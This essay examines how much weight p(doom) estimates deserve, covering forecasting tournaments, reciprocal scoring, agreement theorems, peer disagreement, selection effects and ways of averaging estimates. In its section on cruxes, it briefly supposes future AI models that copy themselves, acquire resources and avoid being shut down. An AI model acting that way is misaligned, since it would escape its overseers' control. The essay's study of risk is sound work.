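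A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus makes the more practical argument in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. They do, but a good record on AI progress makes someone's estimate of doom more credible only if people who are good at near-term questions also have more reliable views about the end of the century.

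### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to examine this link. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI and other global dangers answered questions about risks to humanity and dozens of nearer-term events. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting one another's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median estimates for catastrophe and extinction from any cause. The table shows these above the estimates for AI alone. The experts in the last row are the AI specialists.

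| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The odds in the last row differ by a factor of eight, which is how much three heads in a row would raise the odds that the coin has two heads. The AI experts differed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25 percent or less and another quarter giving 12 percent or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

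People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Their estimates seem to reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, because this pattern would be a strange coincidence if each estimate came only from studying that danger.

Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The format may be part of the reason. In a comment on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often getting feedback more than a week later, after forgetting their own reasoning. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind in a written comment thread. According to a third commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. In *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a critic of the tournament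 concludes that its long-range numbers are more like an opinion poll than like forecasts.

### Accuracy after three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

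| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The outcomes clearly aren't independent, since rapid progress in language models explains all of them, so we can't multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1. The combined evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is probably closer to one of the individual ratios than to 65 to 1.

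Experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected technology to move quickly in both fields, but were more accurate than the superforecasters in only one. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

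Participants easily beat a comparison group of educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Such rules do well on those questions but would be useless for predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views of the century's dangers.

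This result rules out a strong connection between short-range accuracy and p(doom), but not a weak one. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of skill. If the scores correlated at only 0.5 with people's real ability, a true correlation of 0.3 between ability and p(doom) would show up as 0.15. And because the scores combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, they can't show whether people who were right about AI are more afraid of it.

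Forecasters may still be underestimating AI. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, METR, which takes these measurements, reported 3.1 hours for a new model, with more than seven months of the year left.

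### Near-term questions that could change minds

A surprise about AI progress should change someone's p(doom) only if they think faster progress makes doom more likely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find near-term questions that matter more, in the project with 22 people where the concerned group ended at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100.

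The participants had much more time for discussion than most people who argue about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments. A lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the groups still disagreed so much, but the participants were probably harder to persuade than average, since the organisers had picked people who strongly disagreed.

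One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the sceptics' answers in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They thought there was about a 1 percent chance of such a finding, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. They would therefore treat it as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10. But they expected to learn almost nothing from the question, because to be coherent, their current estimate of 0.1 percent must equal the average of their later estimates, weighted by probability. If there is no such finding by 2030, their estimate should fall only to 0.09 percent.

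A coherent person can't expect new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. The expected gap between two people can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the near-term event is. Suppose Olga, whose estimate is 20 percent, gives the METR finding a 20 percent chance. She would move to 32 percent if it occurred and to 17 percent if it didn't, so her expected estimate is still 20 percent. The sceptics are nearly certain that there will be no such finding, so they expect her to end up near 17 percent and the gap to shrink by about 3 points.

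The real cruxes were weaker than this. One of the best was expected to close about 5 percent of the gap by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Concerned participants would have changed their estimates a good deal after a year-long war between major powers, because it might set off a race to build dangerous AI. Sceptics' estimates depended more on new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI's abilities were weak cruxes, so the surprising results on the tournament's AI questions would probably not have brought the two groups much closer.

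One reason is that the two groups already agreed about much of what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Some of that agreement comes from the broader set of outcomes, which includes very low human well-being and large falls in population. If the sceptics are right about the timing, no test by 2030 could show it.

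### Forecasts that ran for twenty-five years

One way to test long-range forecasting is to check old forecasts. Open Philanthropy notes that these are often too vague to score, and that even a precise one can become impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant data. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that avoided both problems. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion to back the claim, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

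Lower Brier scores are better, and the averages over all three periods were:

| Subject | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at predicting nuclear proliferation. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came mostly from having a better idea of which countries would get the bomb. They also beat a rule that gave every country a probability equal to the actual rate of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, although both groups beat the same kind of rule. Accuracy fell on both subjects as people predicted further ahead, and it fell two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

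So some people can say something useful about events 25 years ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and most respondents spent about an hour on the whole set of nuclear questions. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which made 65 percent of all answers zero. The successes also involve only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but Pakistan in 10 years and Pakistan in 25 are hardly independent, so the tests overstate the certainty of the specialists' advantage.

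Tetlock and colleagues also considered how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been bigger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A person's record on rare events therefore depends heavily on which of them happened to occur.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate risks, since alarm makes their field seem important. Forecasters did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists overestimated it less than the others did. Both groups' estimates on borders were too low. AI experts may still exaggerate the danger of their own subject, as some suspect, but these results mean we can't assume it.

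Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that would give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted slow changes with known causes, which would affect between 5 and 25 percent of cases over 25 years. A forecaster considering Pakistan in 1988 could study its weapons programme and how other countries had built the bomb, but a forecaster considering AI takeover has no earlier takeovers to study. The 1997 group did answer one question closer to doom, about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 or 100 years, and the last of those periods ends in 2097.

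### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Researchers who can't wait that long may use reciprocal scoring, the method behind some of the bonuses in the 2022 tournament. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The reward shrinks with the square of the gap between the prediction and that median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the truth is the natural answer to give. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls it the stable Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking.

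Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned people to be scored on outcomes, on other people's forecasts, or on neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. The researchers then had two panels of superforecasters rank 13 American policies by how many Covid-19 deaths each would prevent, which nobody can observe directly. The two panels largely agreed.

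Agreement can also form around a bad answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers all match. A lazy guess is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and serious work leads to 500 million. They could settle on any of these answers, because once the others have chosen it, nobody gains by switching. To exclude the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always makes a full effort, that the others know this, and that everyone who does so expects to reach the same result.

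These assumptions are plausible when better research brings people closer together, but months of research on AI doom did not do that. Suppose Olga is in such a tournament and still believes 20 percent. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the other group will come round to her view and give a median of 20 percent, and a three in four chance that its median will be 3 percent. Her best answer is the average, 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 3, or about 7 percent. Her real estimate never appears in the results, and if everyone who agrees with her reasons the same way, the published median will make it look as if hardly anybody holds their view.

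Karger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Someone who has read an obscure article might leave it out of their forecast because the other group won't know about it. Karger and colleagues therefore use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams help with missing facts, but not with an argument that everybody has read and wrongly dismissed, or a fear that everybody has picked up from the same few books. Karger and colleagues rely on the forecasters' good records to rule out such shared biases, but there are no records of the right kind for doom.

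Participants in the 2022 tournament who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could appear even if people with low and high estimates had equally good judgement. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and in a group where most estimates are low, this habit gives people with low estimates a good score for predicting others' answers and people with high estimates a bad one.

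Publishing the tournament's results weakens the method the next time it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who now has to guess what other forecasters will say about AI extinction can start from the tournament's medians. Later estimates may converge for that reason alone, and the agreement would look like progress.

### What a good record does and does not support

A good short-range record helps a listener interpret a person's p(doom). If events that George calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, he probably isn't using the number as a vague word for "fairly likely". That makes his percentages easier to compare with those of another calibrated person, such as Farah, even on questions that nobody can score.

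A record also supports some parts of an estimate better than others. Ben reached 60 percent by multiplying a 75 percent chance of superintelligence by an 80 percent chance of takeover if someone builds it. If he has predicted AI's abilities well for years, we might trust the first figure to within five points, although 2100 is far beyond anything in his record. We would have no similar reason to trust the second. If reasonable values for it run from 5 to 90 percent, his overall probability could be anywhere from 3.5 percent (0.70 × 5) to 72 percent (0.80 × 90), so his record would remove little of the uncertainty.

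A bad forecasting record may be more informative than a good one. Someone who is regularly 95 percent sure of things that then fail to happen within a year is overconfident, and is unlikely to become less so when making estimates about 2100, because they get no feedback on those. But one missed forecast is weak evidence of overconfidence, and many superforecasters who misjudged the speed of AI progress had forecast well for years.

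More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AI with human-level general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. If he does, that will favour the experts' view of how fast AI develops by 9 to 1, but the two groups could still disagree as much as before about whether AI will kill anyone.

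## How much a high estimate should change a listener's mind

Nobody can score a p(doom), but a listener may still learn something about AI from an informed person's estimate. If a structural engineer says a bridge has an 80 percent chance of collapsing, most people will stay off it without asking for the calculations. How much an estimate of 80 percent for doom should change a listener's mind depends on whose opinions the speaker has already taken into account, and on why the listener is hearing from this speaker instead of another.

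### Hinton's two figures

Hinton gave two estimates in one answer at a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024. He said he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent, but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He said a plausible figure that takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20 percent.

The higher figure is his independent impression, the estimate a person reaches from their own reasoning before taking into account what others believe. The lower one is his all-things-considered estimate, which also takes into account other people's opinions and the chance that his own reasoning is wrong. An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments, and leaves out only the fact that they believe their conclusions.

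Hinton lowered his estimate from more than 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent to account for other people's opinions. This cut his odds by a factor of at least four, from above 1 to between 1/9 and 1/4. If his own view was 55 percent and everyone else's averaged 5 percent, he would get 15 percent by giving his own view only a fifth of the weight.

Readers usually see only one of Hinton's two figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only "more than 50 percent", which it describes as his personal estimate. Axios gives only 10 to 20 percent, beside Amodei's 25 and Musk's "as high as 20", and doesn't say which kind of estimate any of them is. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years at another event. Someone who read these one after another might think he keeps changing his mind.

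The line between the two kinds of estimate can be blurry, because most of what anyone knows about AI came from somebody else at some point. *Independent impression*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a similar worry from the economist Robin Hanson. He said it isn't clear whether someone has an impression or a belief when they have just looked something up in an encyclopedia, or when they vaguely remember doing so long ago.

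### Counting the same opinion twice

Averaging independent impressions with estimates that already take other people's views into account can count some people's opinions more than once. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example with three people. On their own, Adam would say 80 percent, and Beatrice and Charlie would each say 40. Beatrice hears Adam's figure, gives it the same weight as her own, and announces 60. Charlie then averages Adam's 80, Beatrice's 60 and his own 40, and also gets 60. The average of the three independent impressions is 53 percent. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's half a time.

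The error doesn't go away when more people join. If seven more people each have an independent impression of 40 percent and average it with all the figures announced so far, each will announce 60 percent. A newcomer then sees nine people at 60 percent and one at 80. The nine would have said 40 percent on their own, and the average of all ten independent impressions is 44 percent.

Counting the same opinion twice can also pull an average down. A listener who averages Bengio's 20 percent with Hinton's 10 to 20 probably counts Bengio twice, since the two men have known each other for decades and Hinton's range includes the opinions of everybody he knows. Hinton's own view, which is higher and is the only new information he could add, has little effect on the average.

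Lewis therefore thinks that people should usually publish their independent impression and keep the all-things-considered estimate for their own decisions. Claire Zabel, in a comment on the essay, would rather hear both. That seems best for p(doom), because a listener who plans to collect several opinions needs independent impressions, while one who will rely on a single expert needs to know what that expert believes after hearing everybody else.

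Another commenter ran simulations of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. Each person announced a mixture of the crowd's average so far and their own observation. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, but individual guesses were most accurate when the crowd's average made up about 78 percent of everyone's mixture. If the others deferred less than that, a person did better still by copying the average, which gave the next person no new information. The simulations are unpublished and depend on their set-up, but they show why sensible people might defer more than is good for the group.

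### Two rational people with the same starting point

A theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to imply that Julia and Karim, at 60 and 80 percent, shouldn't be able to go on disagreeing once they know each other's estimates. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors (credences before the evidence), and their posteriors for an event (credences after the evidence) are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

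To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between Julia and Karim. Julia also has private information, which could have turned out in various ways compatible with M. Since it is common knowledge that her posterior is 60 percent, it must be 60 percent in all of those cases. The probability of takeover given M alone is an average of her posteriors across those cases, so it is also 60 percent. The same reasoning about Karim's private information gives 80 percent. But if they started with the same priors, there is only one probability of takeover given M, so the two posteriors can't both be common knowledge.

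The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), say that merely knowing someone's opinion gives "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". For example, suppose Petra and Rafael both start at 10 percent, or odds of 1/9. Petra finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes her to 31 percent. Rafael finds separate evidence with a ratio of 3, which takes him to 25 percent. When they exchange estimates, each can work out the other's ratio from the shared starting point. The two ratios multiply to 12, which makes the odds 12/9, so both should move to 57 percent.

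So they agree on a figure far above both of their original ones. If Rafael had read only part of the report that Petra read in full, both should instead end at 31 percent. To tell which case they are in, they need to know both the two numbers and how much of their evidence is the same.

The theorem's conditions are far from being met for p(doom). The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues began from different ideas of how the world usually changes, so they had no common prior. The philosopher Harvey Lederman points out further assumptions in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015). For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that both update by conditionalization, the rule that your new credence in a statement is your old credence in it given what you have learned. Christiano, who may say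 33 percent one day and 66 the next with no new evidence, isn't following that rule. A figure on a published list can't be common knowledge in any useful sense if readers don't know which event it refers to or whether it is an independent impression.

Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" raises the question of whether people who keep disagreeing are being honest. Because these conditions fail, continued disagreement about doom doesn't show that anyone is dishonest or irrational. It is also less surprising that months of discussion in forecasting tournaments changed so few minds. For a listener, an estimate of 80 percent is a much poorer summary of what the speaker knows than the theorem would suggest.

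### Equal weight and its critics

Philosophers have looked for a rule that ordinary people could follow. Elga (2007), *Reflection and disagreement*, calls an advisor whose judgement you defer to completely a guru, and one you count as your equal a peer. Elga argues that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own, which is known as the equal-weight view. If Julia could treat every disagreement with her peer Karim as probably his mistake, then after twenty disagreements she would have strong evidence that she is the better judge without anyone having checked an answer, which Elga calls absurd.

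Elga considers the objection that this view would make people suspend judgement about nearly everything that interests them, since their clever friends disagree about it. He replies that in tangled controversies people rarely count their opponents as peers, because they already disagree with them about many connected questions. Opinions on AI are connected in this way. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Those who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Someone with these views can doubt a pessimist's judgement about doom because the pessimist also seems wrong about whether people can switch off AI. A listener with no settled views on these connected questions can't use them to judge the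 experts.

David Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, argues that people's confidence should reflect evidence of their own fallibility. He imagines a student who is 95 percent confident of her answer to a puzzle about rational choice. She then learns that just over 70 percent of specialists agree with her and over 20 percent hold the rival view, so she lowers her confidence to about 75 percent. Likewise, someone who puts the probability of AI doom at 95 percent, or near zero, should ask how they avoided a mistake that equally qualified people made. Christensen admits that his principle is controversial among philosophers, so by its own standard nobody should be very confident of it, but he thinks a person can reasonably follow it while doubting that it is true.

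Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that equal weight leaves out what the evidence supports. Two analysts might have the same evidence, which makes doom 20 percent likely. If one reads it correctly and says 20 while the other blunders and says 80, equal weight moves both to 50, even though the first reasoned better. If both blunder and say 80 and 90, equal weight makes 85 percent reasonable for both, however bad their reasoning was. Kelly thinks the reasonable response depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that people disagree.

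Kelly seems right about what the analysts should believe. But his view doesn't help a listener much if they can't assess the original evidence, because they then have to rely mostly on the experts' opinions. The listener usually isn't a peer either. In an earlier paper, Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question only if they are equals in their exposure to the evidence and arguments as well as in intelligence, honesty and thoroughness. Few listeners are Hinton's peers in this sense, and few AI researchers have read as much about existential risk as the people who work on it full time.

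### How far one high estimate should move a listener

We can instead treat the estimate as evidence, like a test result. Suppose Sofia, who has no expertise, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the case for doom is strong, meaning that someone who weighed all the available evidence well would find doom likely. She thinks that 30 out of 100 informed people would put the probability of doom at 80 percent or more if the case is strong, and that 10 out of 100 still would if it is weak, because some people exaggerate or reason badly. She then hears a randomly chosen informed person say 80 percent.

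The likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3. Her odds rise from 1/9 to 3/9, so her credence that the case is strong goes from 10 to 25 percent. Her p(doom) also depends on how likely she thinks doom is if the case is strong and if it is weak. If she thinks those probabilities are 80 percent and 2 percent, her p(doom) rises from about 10 percent (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 2) to about 22 percent (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 2).

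Hearing the speaker's estimate more than doubles Sofia's own, but leaves it far below 80 percent. Simply adopting the speaker's number would mean treating the speaker as a guru. Sofia must also be prepared to lower her estimate. If the speaker had given a lower figure, her credence that the case is strong should have fallen to 8 percent.

The calculation depends on the speaker being chosen at random, but people rarely hear a p(doom) that way. A television producer who wants an alarming guest will look until they find one. Sofia learns from the broadcast only that at least one of the people the producer could have invited would say 80 percent. With ten candidates, the probability of that is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, if the case is strong, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, if it is weak.

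| People the producer can choose from | Likelihood ratio | Sofia's credence that the case is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 50 | 1.005 | 10% |

With fifty candidates, Sofia should hardly change her mind. Among thousands of AI researchers, someone would say 80 percent whether or not the case for it was good. The same holds for a guest whom a producer picked for saying that the risk is practically zero. She could still learn from the guest's arguments if she can judge them.

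Selection matters less when the pool is small. Only three people shared the Turing Award for deep learning, so finding an alarmed person among them is more informative than finding one among all the authors at a big conference. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes two of the three, Hinton and Bengio. It mentions LeCun, who dismisses the danger, only as their co-winner. Everyone it quotes had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Such a page shows that some very distinguished researchers are worried, but not how common the worry is.

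### Ten speakers with one argument

Suppose Sofia heard, by chance, ten independent speakers who each gave an estimate of 80 percent. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, they would multiply her odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and make her more than 99.9 percent sure that the case is strong. If all ten had taken their figure from the same book, they would count as one speaker, and she should be only 25 percent sure.

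Real groups are somewhere in between. If the errors in n estimates all have correlation ρ with one another, the average of those estimates is about as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With ten speakers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. If Sofia treats them as 1.8 independent speakers, her odds rise by a factor of about 7, which brings her probability to 45 percent. A thousand speakers with the same correlation count as just under two independent ones and would bring it only to 50 percent.

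People who share an argument may each have judged it for themselves. If ten capable people each looked for a flaw in it and found none, Sofia has some reason to think it has no obvious flaw. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all learned to think about AI from the same few writers, because they will tend to miss the same things. She could ask a speaker what persuaded them, and whether they had reached a similar figure before meeting others who held it.

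### Who goes into the field, and which arguments reach a listener

Selection can divide a profession even if nobody is looking for alarming guests. Suppose 20 of 100 AI students are alarmed about the risk. Ten of them go to work on AI safety, along with two of the other students, and the rest take ordinary research jobs. Alarmed people now make up 83 percent of the safety researchers (10 of 12) and 11 percent of the ordinary researchers (10 of 88), compared with 20 percent of the original class, even though nobody has changed their mind.

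Pessimists and sceptics can each say that the other side's experts are self-selected. Kestin and Soares mention that AI researchers' estimates could be too low because people who think a technology will kill everyone are less likely to spend their lives building it. This concern applies to the AI Impacts surveys.

A similar filter affects which arguments a listener hears. Suppose there are twenty good considerations about AI risk, ten on each side, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for its side. Someone who knew all twenty would end up where they started. But also suppose that worried people have spent years searching and have written up eight of the ten reasons for worry, while people who find the idea silly have spent an afternoon on it and written up three of the ten reasons against. A listener who reads all eleven sees five more reasons for worry than against it. That multiplies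 the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and moves a listener who started at 10 percent to about 46 percent, even though all eleven arguments are good.

Someone who reads only articles that set out to debunk AI risk might meet the reverse, eight reasons against and three for, and would lower their estimate from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent. Either reader could be careful and honest at every step. To correct for the one-sided selection, they would have to estimate how many good arguments nobody has written down, which is very hard.

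### Familiarity with the arguments

A listener could give sceptics' low estimates less weight if most sceptics had never encountered the arguments for doom. Field suggests that this unfamiliarity partly explains their scepticism. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mainly authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Although the paper's title mentions p(doom), the survey didn't ask anyone for theirs.

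In the sample, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Many didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives the impression that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

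People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned about the risks. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Field nevertheless concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong.

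The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. AI safety researchers both know the terms and worry about the risk, so including them could produce much of such a weak correlation. There were very few of them, apparently only seven, since their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and sceptics less likely.

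He also randomly assigned each respondent a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew the arguments, but reading for under five minutes is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that point in the survey.

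In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that consisted of about an hour of talk, conversation and questions. Before the event, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave estimates no higher than people who had heard little. Both this and the high median of 40 to 60 percent probably reflect who chose to attend. People who know little about the subject may come mainly because something has already alarmed them. Beforehand, 93 percent of the 89 people in the study agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

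The event changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it, which could easily be chance. Confidence also rose most among the newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Someone who confidently gives a high estimate may therefore have first heard the arguments in detail that evening.

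The study has serious limits. About 180 people attended the talk, and half of them are missing from the results. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, and no comparison group heard a different talk. People who have just listened to a warning may also feel some pressure to sound worried, even in an anonymous poll. The moderator raised counterarguments, but the audience still heard the case for doom from someone who had written a book about it.

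### Averaging a divided group

A listener can avoid some of these problems by looking at the estimates of a whole group. Hanania asks what a non-expert should do when the field can't agree on anything, and notes that the experts in one 2022 chart put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent. The listener could take an average, but the result depends on which kind. In the table, five people start with estimates of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 80 percent for the same event, and then one answer changes at a time.

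| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 25, 80 | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| The 1 becomes 0.01 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| The 80 becomes 99 | 28% | 10% | 22% |
| The 10 becomes 20 | 26% | 20% | 15% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it against pranks and misunderstandings. But if two of five people answered 99 percent because they had noticed something the other three missed, the median would still be one of the other three's answers.

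High estimates affect the mean most. If someone lowers their estimate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, they have become about a hundred times less worried, but the mean hardly changes. If a listener thinks that exactly one of the five people has the correct probability and has no idea which one, the listener should adopt the mean, for the same reason that Nora should average over her models.

The geometric mean of odds responds to extremes at both ends. If all five people see new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the geometric mean of their odds triples, whether they update before or after someone combines their answers. The order does matter for the ordinary mean, which is 37 percent if each person updates first and 49 percent if someone takes the mean first and then updates it.

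Any average of the estimates will lie between the lowest and the highest. That makes sense when people have read the same things and judged them differently. But Petra and Rafael had separate evidence, and the right answer was 57 percent, while any average of their estimates would lie between 25 and 31 percent.

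## What a high estimate shows about the person who gives it

A listener who can't judge the evidence about AI can still ask why somebody says 80 percent. The speaker may have estimated it by working out how a takeover would happen. But people also give alarming numbers to make others act, to show which side they are on, to impress, to sell something, or because they are frightened. A speaker can have several of these reasons at once. A parent who shouts that a child is about to fall is frightened and wants somebody to act, and may also have judged the danger correctly. So a motive for giving a high number isn't enough to show that the number is wrong.

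Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a useful test case because Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning but stayed at the company.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge graduate, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

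Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" have one. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

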